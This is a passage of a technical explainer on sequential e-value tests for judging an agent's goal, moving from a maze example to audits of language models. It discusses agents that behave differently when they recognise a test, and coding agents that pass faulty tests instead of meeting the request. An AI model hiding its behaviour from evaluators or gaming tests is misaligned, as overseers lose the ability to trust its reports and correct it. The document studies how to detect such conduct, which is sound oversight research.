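Suppose the agent heads for the brighter exit, which is the cheese exit in 60 per cent of mazes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of its behaviour is 0.192 nats from the corner goal's predictions and 0.023 from the cheese goal's. The log of the ratio therefore grows by an average of 0.169 nats per episode, and the test rejects the corner goal after 20 episodes on average. That rejection is correct, but an investigator who then concludes that the agent wants cheese is wrong. A Bayesian who considers only these two goals does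 worse. After 100 episodes the agent has, on average, taken the cheese exit 20 more times than the corner exit, and a lead of 20 gives posterior odds of 23 million to one in favour of a goal the agent doesn't have.

Choi gives a similar example from forecasting. A test for increased variance responds to the squared distance between each observation and its forecast, which also increases when the mean changes. If the proposed correction multiplies the variance by 1.8, a mean shift of about 0.57 standard deviations is enough to make evidence for the correction grow, even though the variance hasn't changed.

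The true goal can also lose if its model overestimates the agent's competence. Suppose the cheese hypothesis assigns a 95 per cent probability to a cheese-seeker taking the cheese exit, the corner hypothesis still assigns 30 per cent, and the agent is a cheese-seeker that takes that exit 60 per cent of the time. The agent's behaviour diverges from the true goal's predictions by 0.556 nats, but from the false goal's by only 0.192. The corner goal wins because each corner choice multiplies the ratio in its favour by 14. If the cheese hypothesis assumed a rate below about 85 per cent, the cheese goal would win even though its predicted rate was wrong.

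Choi's simulations show how much of this error a test can tolerate. The real shift in the mean was 0.45. A test set to exactly this shift confirmed the correction in every run, after a median of 16 observations, and a test set to half the real shift also did so in every run, after a median of 23. Setting the test to twice the real shift brought the log drift to zero, and 81.8 per cent of runs confirmed the correction within 200 observations only by chance. With any larger shift, the correction would have predicted worse than no correction at all. Understating the agent's competence therefore mostly delays the verdict, but overstating it can reverse the verdict.

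### Episodes that count more than once

The behaviour model also assumes that episodes are independent. If an investigator runs each maze three times with different random seeds, but the policy is deterministic, all three runs give the same choice and each maze contributes three factors instead of one. A lead of one maze then counts as a lead of three and gives a ratio of 12.7, while a lead of two counts as six and gives 161. The test therefore rejects at a true lead of two, which a corner-seeker reaches with probability (3/7)², or 18 per cent.

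Widening the range of permitted cheese-exit rates wouldn't fix this. Once the investigator has seen the first run, the second is certain to repeat it, whatever the agent's competence. After a cheese choice, the expected factor for the next copy is therefore 7/3.

If the investigator doesn't know how closely the runs in one maze are related, the safest approach is to average their factors and multiply the averages across mazes. The average is valid under any dependence within a maze. *E-values as unnormalized weights in multiple testing* cites a proof by Vovk and Wang that essentially no other symmetric way of combining e-values with this property does better. When the three copies are identical, the average equals a single factor, as it should. When the runs are independent, averaging wastes information. Multiplying the factors from three independent runs of a cheese-seeker gains 1.02 nats,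 but averaging them gains only 0.51.

### Allowing for errors of limited size

Allowing a range of competence in a composite null covers one way the model can be wrong. A broader approach allows any departure from the model up to a stated size, usually measured by the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. At the fork, this distance is the difference between two cheese-exit rates, so an allowance of ε = 0.1 around a rate of 0.3 includes corner-seekers with rates from 0.2 to 0.4.

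Peter Huber introduced this approach to sequential tests in 1965. He worried that one observation with a factor near zero or infinity could ruin a whole likelihood ratio. For example, if the model gives corner-seekers a cheese-exit rate of 1 per cent and the investigator bets on a rate of 0.7, one cheese choice multiplies the ratio by 70. A slip in either of the first two episodes is then enough to reject the corner goal. If corner-seekers actually slip 6 per cent of the time, this happens in 11.6 per cent of runs, and later slips cause further false rejections. Huber clipped the factors to keep each one between a lower and an upper limit. He proved that with the right limits, the test minimises the worst-case error probabilities when both hypotheses may be off by ε.

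Huber didn't explain how to set the thresholds for a chosen alpha. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, solve this by turning his statistic into an e-process. They divide each clipped factor by an upper bound on its expected value over the widened null:

(expected clipped factor under the original null) + ε × (upper limit − lower limit)

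The second term is the most that a shift of ε can add to the expected value of a quantity that stays between the two limits. At the fork with ε = 0.1, Huber's equations give limits of 1.70 and 0.59. The divisor is 1.033, so the final factors are 1.65 for cheese and 0.57 for the corner. Their expected value is 1 when the agent chooses cheese at a rate of 0.4, the highest rate that ε allows, so the guarantee holds up to that rate but not above it.

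The guarantee holds even if the agent's behaviour changes in every episode, including in response to earlier results, as long as each episode's probabilities, given the past, stay within ε of the model. This covers a corner-seeker that becomes confused after several unfamiliar mazes, which a model with one fixed level of competence can't represent.

#### The cost of the allowance

The allowance ε must be less than half the total variation distance between the two hypotheses, because otherwise their widened versions overlap. At the ordinary fork the distance is 0.4, so ε must be below 0.2. At the weaker fork, with rates of 0.55 and 0.45, ε must be below 0.05. Mazes that barely distinguish the goals therefore slow the test down and also leave almost no room for errors in the model, since a small error can account for the whole difference between the goals.

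Saha and Ramdas tested their method on normal data with 1 per cent of observations drawn from a very wide Cauchy distribution. When the null was true apart from this contamination, the robust e-process didn't grow, while the ordinary likelihood ratio fluctuated erratically. With clean data from the alternative, the robust version grew more slowly, but the gap narrowed as they reduced ε. Each curve averages only ten simulations, so the error guarantee rests on the proof, not these experiments.

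Their method protects the null and also prepares for the least favourable alternative. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, widen only the null and look for the fastest-growing factor against the actual agent. For a known alternative and a finite number of possible outcomes, applying the reverse information projection to the widened null gives the best factor, which is again a clipped likelihood ratio. For the cheese-seeker at the fork with ε = 0.1, the nearest corner-seeker has a rate of 0.4, which gives the factors of 1.75 and 0.5.

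The two methods differ little here. If the cheese-seeker's real rate is 0.7, the 2026 factors gain 0.184 nats per episode and the 2024 factors gain 0.180. If the real rate is only 0.6, the 2024 factors gain more, at 0.074 nats compared with 0.059, and reach a ratio of 20 in about 41 episodes instead of 51.

An allowance for total variation helps more at the fork with three exits, where a behaviour model can be wrong in more ways. With ε = 0.1, the factors for cheese, corner and water change from 3, 0.33 and 1 to 2, 0.4 and 1. The corner-seeker with probabilities of 0.25, 0.6 and 0.15 now has an expected factor of 0.89, so the guarantee covers it. The evidence from a cheese-seeker falls from 0.439 to 0.233 nats per episode, so reaching 20 takes about 13 episodes instead of 7.

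The investigator rarely knows the alternative, so the 2026 method estimates it from earlier episodes and recalculates the clipping limits each time. Saha and Ramdas consider an agent that is outside the widened null and takes every exit at least sometimes. They prove that, with two exits, the expected log evidence after n episodes is at most ln(n + 1) nats below the ideal. After 100 episodes the shortfall is at most 4.6 nats, compared with an ideal of 18.4 nats for a cheese-seeker that takes the cheese exit with probability 0.7. With three exits, the shortfall after 100 episodes is at most 8.5 nats.

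If the agent's cheese-exit rate is below 0.2, this version, like other plug-in bets, can reject the corner goal because the agent is more reliable than the model predicts. An investigator who wants evidence against the goal itself should extend the null to cover rates down to zero.

Allowances for different errors add up. If the investigator allows competence levels with cheese-exit rates of up to 0.4 and then adds ε = 0.1 for other departures, the null includes rates up to 0.5, and so includes an agent that picks exits at random. Any further allowance would also include agents that choose the cheese exit more than half the time. No method can then reject the corner goal for a cheese-seeker whose rate falls inside the null, because that agent's divergence from the null is zero.

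### Checks on agents whose goal is known

None of these methods determines how large the allowance should be. An investigator could estimate it by training agents whose goal isn't in doubt and observing them at the fork. For example, the investigator could reward a batch of agents for reaching the corner, with cheese scattered through the training mazes so that the two goals rarely coincide, and then measure how often each agent takes the cheese exit.

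Counting false rejections is an inefficient check. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-rejection rate is below 5 per cent, the investigator would need to run the test on 59 known corner-seekers without a single rejection. Even a test with a true rate of 3.4 per cent would pass this check only 13 per cent of the time. Measuring cheese-exit rates uses the data better. From a thousand episodes with one agent, the investigator can estimate a rate near 0.3 to within about three percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, and check directly whether the expected factor is at most 1.

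Spreading the episodes over many agents is better than running one agent for longer, because differences between agents can break the guarantees. In the example where half the corner-seekers have a rate of 0.1 and half a rate of 0.5, pooling all their episodes would give a misleadingly reassuring rate of 0.3. The null has to cover the clumsiest corner-seekers the investigator wants to protect, not just the average one.

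Known agents can also replace the behaviour model. Suppose the investigator runs the agent under investigation and 19 known corner-seekers for 30 episodes each, and rejects the corner goal if the agent under investigation chooses the cheese more often than any of the others. If that agent is a corner-seeker of the same kind, each of the 20 agents is equally likely to have the highest count, so the probability of a false rejection is at most 1/20. This test requires no assumption about competence, distance or dependence within an agent's record, but it requires a fixed number of episodes and 19 trained agents for one test at the 5 per cent level.

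Both uses of known agents assume that they resemble the agent under investigation, but the training that makes their goal certain also makes them less like it. Agents trained with scattered cheese have learned to walk past it. An agent that has only seen cheese in the corner may seek the corner just as much but hesitate when the cheese is elsewhere, so its cheese-exit rate could be higher than any reference agent's. The investigator can reduce this difference by training the known agents on the original mazes first and only briefly on the altered ones, but can't be sure of eliminating it.

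### Agents that recognise a test

The repairs so far concern how an agent behaves during the test, so they don't help if it behaves differently elsewhere. *Evaluation awareness* is an agent's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Suppose an agent goes for the cheese whenever it recognises a test and for the corner otherwise. If it recognises every test, any test record is equally probable under "seeks cheese" and "seeks cheese when tested", so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 and the divergence is zero. The investigator will correctly reject the hypothesis that the agent acts as a corner-seeker in these mazes, and further episodes will only strengthen that result. An allowance of ε can't cover this agent either, because it limits departures from the model only during the test.

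An agent that recognises tests imperfectly is still hard to detect. If it notices 90 per cent of tests, it takes the cheese exit with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The investigator would need about 800 episodes to distinguish this from a steady 0.7, even if they knew exactly how competent a cheese-seeker is. Without that knowledge, they cannot distinguish the two, because an ordinary cheese-seeker may well have a rate of 0.66.

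The useful evidence comes from episodes that the agent doesn't take for tests, such as records of ordinary use in which the cheese and the corner happened to lie in different directions. The investigator can pair each of these with a test episode in a similar maze and look only at pairs where the agent chose the cheese in one episode and the corner in the other. If the agent behaves the same way in both settings, and the two choices are independent, the cheese choice is equally likely to come from either episode, whatever the agent's goal or competence. For the agent that recognises every test, the cheese choice comes from the test episode in 84 per cent of such pairs. A likelihood ratio of 0.84 against 0.5 then gains an average of 0.15 nats per pair, including pairs where the choices agree, and reaches 20 after about 20 pairs.

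The comparison fails if the agent also recognises the supposedly ordinary episodes as tests, or if those mazes differ from the test mazes in a way that affects its choices. It also does not identify the agent's goal. But a rejection would show that the agent's behaviour in tests is not a reliable guide to its behaviour in use, however strong the evidence from the test record.

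## Sequential tests used on AI systems

Researchers have recently begun to use anytime-valid tests on real language models to find the inputs on which a model fails too often, detect changes in its outputs, stop runs that are going wrong, and check which model a company is actually serving. Most of these tests compare a running statistic with a threshold, as the tests at the fork do, but their null hypotheses are much easier to turn into probabilities than a goal is.

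### Searching for a model's weak spots

People who evaluate AI systems often choose test cases as they go, concentrate on areas where the system looks weak, and stop when they think they have seen enough. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that they often use as few as 10 to 50 cases. Such a sample can't estimate the system's average accuracy, because the auditor has deliberately looked for hard cases. Zhou and colleagues therefore define two null hypotheses that it can test:

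- The *model's null* is that the system has no failure mode. Every subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of the inputs has an average score of at least q.
- The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's way of choosing cases will find a failure mode. From some point no later than case m, every subgroup the auditor picks has an average score below q.

To test the model's null, the auditor picks a subgroup, draws a random case from it and bets that the system's accuracy there is below q. Suppose q is 0.83 and the auditor bets on an accuracy of 0.6. An error then multiplies the evidence by 0.4/0.17 = 2.35, and a correct answer by 0.6/0.83 = 0.72. If the subgroup's accuracy is 0.6, the evidence grows on average by 0.148 nats per case and reaches 20 after about 20 cases. As with the choice of mazes, the auditor can pick each subgroup in response to earlier results without raising the false-rejection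 rate above alpha.

An auditor usually needs some time to find a weak subgroup, and bets placed before then lose money. One test that Zhou and colleagues propose splits the initial stake among many possible starting times, so part of it is left when the auditor finds the subgroup. The test also estimates the failure rate from earlier cases.

A fruitless search before case m doesn't contradict the auditor's null that the search will succeed, because the auditor may still find a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test can reject a false auditor's null before then with probability above alpha. Their test therefore starts at case m and bets that the chosen subgroups score at least q. From then on, the auditor tracks both e-processes and stops when either reaches 1/alpha. As with a list of rival goals, the threshold needs no correction for testing two hypotheses, because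 the two nulls can't both be true.

In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that did worse on the chemistry questions in GPQA, a science benchmark. They ran each setting 100 times with an alpha of 0.05 and a minimum subgroup size of 5 per cent. An auditor that knew where the weakness was could reject the model's null hypothesis after 15 to 25 cases. Auditors that learned from earlier answers found the weakness more often than those with a sampling plan fixed in advance.

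With the fixed plans, the test often rejected the auditor's null, which means the flawed system passed. Zhou and colleagues note that this is mathematically correct, because the system did pass those particular audits, but people could mistake it for proof of robustness. They show that passing implies robustness only in the limit of a large budget, and only if the auditor's strategy is certain to eventually find a failure mode if one exists. A goal test has the same weakness if its scenarios don't distinguish the goals.

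The second experiment used a real language-model system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human annotators labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the annotators in 88 per cent of comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 per cent across categories. With q at 0.83, a test of average accuracy would have missed the low accuracy in some categories. The adaptive auditor didn't know the categories, yet it sampled the least accurate ones most often (the rank correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84). All these auditors were algorithms, so it is still unknown how well the method works with human auditors.

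### Detecting a change in behaviour

A developer who fine-tunes a model after its safety evaluation needs to know whether the evaluation still applies. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this. The test gives each prompt to the old and new models, and a scoring function rates both answers between 0 and 1. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two score distributions is at most ε.

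A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier prompts which scores are more common with the old model. For each new prompt, the investigator multiplies the evidence by:

(1 + φ(old model's score) − φ(new model's score)) / exp(ε)

The network's output stays between −1/2 and 1/2, so the factor can't be negative. If ε is zero and the null is true, the two scores have the same distribution, the two φ terms cancel on average, and the expected factor is 1. The distance is defined as the largest average difference that any permitted network could produce, so for a positive ε the numerator averages at most 1 + ε under the null, which is less than exp(ε). Each factor is below 2, so reaching a threshold of 20 takes at least five prompts.

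Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma) to remove their safety training, producing ten altered checkpoints of each. They then tested whether the toxicity of each checkpoint's answers differed from that of the original model's answers, with an alpha of 0.05 and up to 2,000 prompts per run. In practice, the test needed hundreds of prompts to detect a difference. For Llama 3, it detected even the checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80 per cent of runs.

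They also compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds and up to 4,000 prompts. The false-positive rate stayed below 5 per cent for all three models. But with 24 repetitions, that means at most one false positive per model, and a test with a true false-positive rate of 10 per cent would produce one or none 29 per cent of the time. The proof supports the guarantee much more strongly than this check does.

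### Stopping an agent that is failing

A language-model agent may take many steps to complete a task, and developers often use a second model, a *verifier*, to score the work after each step. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) turns these scores into a sequential test. The null hypothesis is that the agent's final output will be correct, so a false rejection stops a run that would have succeeded.

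The test statistic is the probability of the scores so far among unsuccessful runs, divided by their probability among successful runs. These probabilities are unknown, so a classifier estimates the ratio from past runs with known outcomes. The estimated ratio may not be an e-process, in which case a threshold of 1/alpha doesn't guarantee a false alarm rate of at most alpha. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold using a separate group of successful runs. They record the highest ratio each run reached and choose a threshold that few successful runs would exceed, with a margin for the limited sample. Because they use the highest ratio, the threshold accounts for checking the ratio after every step.

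To keep false alarms within 5 per cent, with the same split between two sources of error as in their experiments, this calibration needs at least 116 successful runs. With fewer runs, the procedure never rejects the null hypothesis.

They compared several methods on six sets of mathematics problems and questions. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, the results for a permitted false-alarm rate of 40 per cent were:

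| Method | Successful runs stopped | Unsuccessful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on 1/alpha | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |

The second method exceeded the limit by only one percentage point here, but it also exceeded the limit on a set of mathematics problems. It used a slightly looser threshold at the last step, which would have preserved the guarantee if the ratios had been exact. Sadhuka and colleagues attribute the excess to errors in the estimates.

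A 40 per cent false-alarm rate would be far too high for deciding whether to release an agent, but it can be reasonable when the aim is to save computation. On the mathematics problems, letting every run finish gave 57 per cent accuracy. E-valuator reached 49 per cent with 84 per cent of the tokens, while three other methods needed more than 98 per cent of the tokens for similar accuracy.

### Checking which model is answering

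Companies that resell access to language models can secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents an audit called IRIS, whose null hypothesis is that every answer comes from the advertised model. The auditor asks for random digits or coin flips, because language models are poor at producing random sequences and each has its own biases, which help identify it.

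The main version of IRIS estimates the necessary number of queries from a pilot and fixes it before the audit starts. Zhang and colleagues prefer this because a customer can then work out the cost, and challenge the plan, in advance. They also tried two sequential versions, an e-process and Wald's test, on 2,000 streams of answers with an alpha of 0.05 and a maximum of 200 queries. The advertised model was a version of Qwen3, and 30 per cent of the answers came from a substitute:

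| Substitute | Detected by the e-process | Average queries with the e-process |
|---|---|---|
| Different size of model from the same family | More than 99% | 28 |
| A distinct model | More than 99% | 68 |
| Same model at a different temperature | 0.95% | About 200 (the maximum) |

When every answer came from the substitute, the first two averages fell to 8 and 17 queries. Diverting only 30 per cent of requests therefore made the audit 3.5 to 4 times as long. This is close to the factor of 3.3 expected if audit length were inversely proportional to the share diverted.

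*Temperature* is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Changing it shifted the answers so little that the detection rate was barely above the false-positive rate of 0.45 per cent. Zhang and colleagues don't regard a change of temperature as a substitution, so the low detection rate isn't a failure of the audit. Wald's test had a false-positive rate of 2.35 per cent, which was higher than the e-process's rate, but both were below the 5 per cent limit.

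In the same audit, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same open model. They could tell the two providers apart in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to differences in numerical precision and software. An investigator who switches providers between episodes may therefore be combining evidence about slightly different agents.

### Rankings, capabilities and early stopping

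*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (ICML 2026) presents SERPANT, a method that ranks models from people's pairwise preferences. It controls the familywise error rate at any monitoring time and, according to the paper, could substantially reduce the amount of human annotation needed. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian rule for capability tests. The rule stops testing when the estimate is precise enough, but continues longer if the measured success rate is below 1 per cent, to avoid missing rare successes.

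Some sampling methods stop early without controlling an error rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) proposes sampling answers to a prompt until the estimated failure rate stabilises, and reports that gains diminish after roughly 20 to 50 samples. But if a model fails 1 per cent of the time, 50 samples contain no failures in about 60 per cent of cases, and the estimate is then stable at an incorrect value of zero.

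*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) builds a separate e-process for each possible answer to a prompt. Each e-process tests the null hypothesis that the model gives that answer with a probability no higher than a stated level. The method can stop sampling once it rejects the null for one answer, and it limits the chance of ever certifying an answer that isn't dominant.

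### Why these nulls are not goals

All these null hypotheses concern what a system does, such as how often it fails, how its outputs are distributed, which model produced them or which model people prefer. None of them concerns what a system is trying to achieve. The four main studies can therefore get the null's probabilities without a behaviour model:

| Study | Null hypothesis | Source of the probabilities under the null |
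|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | No large subgroup scores below q | The auditor's chosen standard |
| Richter and colleagues | The outputs have changed by at most ε | Answers from the old model |
| Sadhuka and colleagues | The run will succeed | Past runs with known outcomes |
| Zhang and colleagues | The advertised model gives every answer | Answers from a trusted copy |

At the fork, the corresponding null hypothesis would be that the agent takes the cheese exit at most 30 per cent of the time. Reading this as a claim about the corner goal requires an assumption about the agent's competence.

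An agent's behaviour can change while its goal stays the same. If further training raises a corner-seeker's success rate at the fork from 60 to 90 per cent, a test for behavioural change will eventually detect it, although the agent still seeks the corner. Conversely, if training turns a corner-seeker into an equally competent cheese-seeker, a test in mazes with cheese in the corner won't detect the new goal.

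A limited search of research preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that applied a sequential test to a hypothesis about a trained language model's goal. The search didn't cover forums or company reports, so such a study may exist. The closest work on trained or simulated agents doesn't test this kind of hypothesis. Gauthier and colleagues tested simulated game-playing agents, with equilibrium play or a stated policy as the null hypothesis. Krishnamurthy studies an agent that itself runs a sequential test, and infers from when it stops how bad the agent considers each kind of error. The investigator analyses the agent's stopping rule but doesn't use one to test the agent's goal.

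Other researchers study language models' goals without sequential tests. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses six measures of misalignment, one of which involves asking a model "What are your goals?" a fixed 300 times. The answers show what a model says its goals are, but models with different goals may give the same answer. The answers also need interpretation, and the researchers had to add a category after finding that goals such as retiring to a cottage by a lake had been counted as misaligned.

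### An illustrative protocol for a language-model agent

The following protocol is an illustration, not an established method, and all its numbers are invented. An investigator wants to know whether a coding agent aims to do what the user asked or to make the automated tests pass. The agent was trained on tasks where meeting the user's written request also passed the tests.

1. State the rival goals. Besides "meet the request" and "pass the tests", the investigator lists "do whatever takes least code", because that goal could also explain much of the agent's behaviour.

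2. Fix the behaviour model and the allowed competence. The investigator trains several reference agents with rewards only for passing tests, then observes them on tasks where the request and the tests conflict. If the clumsiest of them meets the request in 30 per cent of these conflicts, the investigator might add an allowance of 10 points and assume that a test-seeker does so at most 40 per cent of the time.

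3. Choose the null. Releasing an agent that only wants to pass tests is the mistake to avoid, so "pass the tests" is the null. "Do whatever takes least code" is a second null with its own e-process, and the investigator releases the agent only after rejecting both.

4. Write distinguishing scenarios. Each scenario is a new task with a faulty test, so that no program can both meet the request and pass every test. In half the scenarios, meeting the request takes less code than passing the faulty test, and in the other half it takes more. The agent keeps no memory between scenarios, and they resemble its ordinary work as closely as possible, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently.

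5. Fix each bet before its outcome. Against the first null, meeting the request multiplies the evidence by 1.75, passing the faulty test multiplies it by 0.5, and doing neither leaves it unchanged. A grader who can't see the running total classifies each result.

6. Choose alpha from the costs of error. If releasing a test-seeker would be 100 times as bad as the average loss the investigator is willing to accept, the threshold is 100 and alpha is 0.01.

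7. Report the whole evidence path, including the scenarios, the bets, every result and the reason for stopping.

The factors in step 5 are valid if, whatever has happened so far, a test-seeker is at least one and a half times as likely to pass the faulty test as to meet the request. This is the same as the 40 per cent limit when the agent always does one or the other. The condition applies to the grader's classifications, so the same grader should classify the reference agents' results. Otherwise, grading errors could make test-seekers appear to meet the request more often than the null allows.

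The limit in step 2 also has to be an upper limit, not a best estimate. *Many Steps into One* (2026) shows the problem with an estimate in a different setting, where Wald's test is used to decide whether a language-model agent can replace a chain of reasoning with a stored shortcut. If the test relies on an estimate of the agent's accuracy without the shortcut, the probability of wrongly accepting the shortcut can exceed the test's stated limit. The paper proposes a test whose guarantee holds whatever that accuracy is.

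If the agent meets the request in 70 per cent of scenarios, the evidence grows by 0.184 nats per scenario and reaches a factor of 100 after about 25 scenarios. Rejecting the second null, that the agent minimises code, takes about 50 scenarios because only half of them provide evidence against it. In the other half, meeting the request takes less code, so an agent that minimises code would also meet it.

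Skipping the second null would save time but make the test less safe. An agent that always chose the option that took less code would meet the request half the time. The test could then correctly reject "pass the tests" for up to a fifth of such agents, and the investigator would release them even though their goal isn't to meet the request either.

A possible record against the first null shows why step 7 matters:

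| Scenarios so far | Met the request | Passed the faulty test | Evidence against "pass the tests" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 22 |
| 16 | 10 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 24 | 17 | 7 | 106 |

A report that gave only the final value of 106 would omit the six scenarios in which the agent passed the faulty test four times. If all four passes involved the same kind of task, the agent may pursue different goals in different settings, and the investigator should look into this before releasing the agent. Reporting the full path also lets readers apply their own thresholds.

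Existing studies support some of these steps much better than others:

| Step | What studies of language models have done | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the rival goals | Asked models about their goals, without rival hypotheses | Whether a short list of goals can describe such an agent |
| 2. Fix the behaviour model and competence | Calibrated thresholds on past runs with known outcomes | Whether reference agents err as often as the agent under test |
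| 3. Choose the null | Tested paired nulls about failure rates | A goal as the null |
| 4. Write distinguishing scenarios | Chosen cases adaptively to expose failures | Scenarios that separate goals, in a sequential test |
| 5. Fix each bet in advance | Done by Zhou and colleagues and Richter and colleagues | Bets derived from goals |
| 6. Choose alpha from the costs | Mostly used an alpha of 0.05 | An alpha based on the cost of releasing the wrong agent |
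| 7. Report the evidence path | Zhou and colleagues plotted the path of one audit | Whether the path reveals agents with several goals |

Step 2 is the weakest because nobody can check an agent's goal the way Sadhuka and colleagues checked answers to label their past runs. The investigator has to assume that rewarding the reference agents only for passing tests gave them the goal of passing tests, and that these agents resemble the one under investigation.

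A first trial could mix reference agents trained for each goal, without telling the testers which goal each agent was trained for. As with the known corner-seekers, measuring how often each test-seeker meets the request would use the data better than counting how many are wrongly cleared. If some test-seekers meet the request in more than 40 per cent of conflicts, the limit in step 2 is too low.
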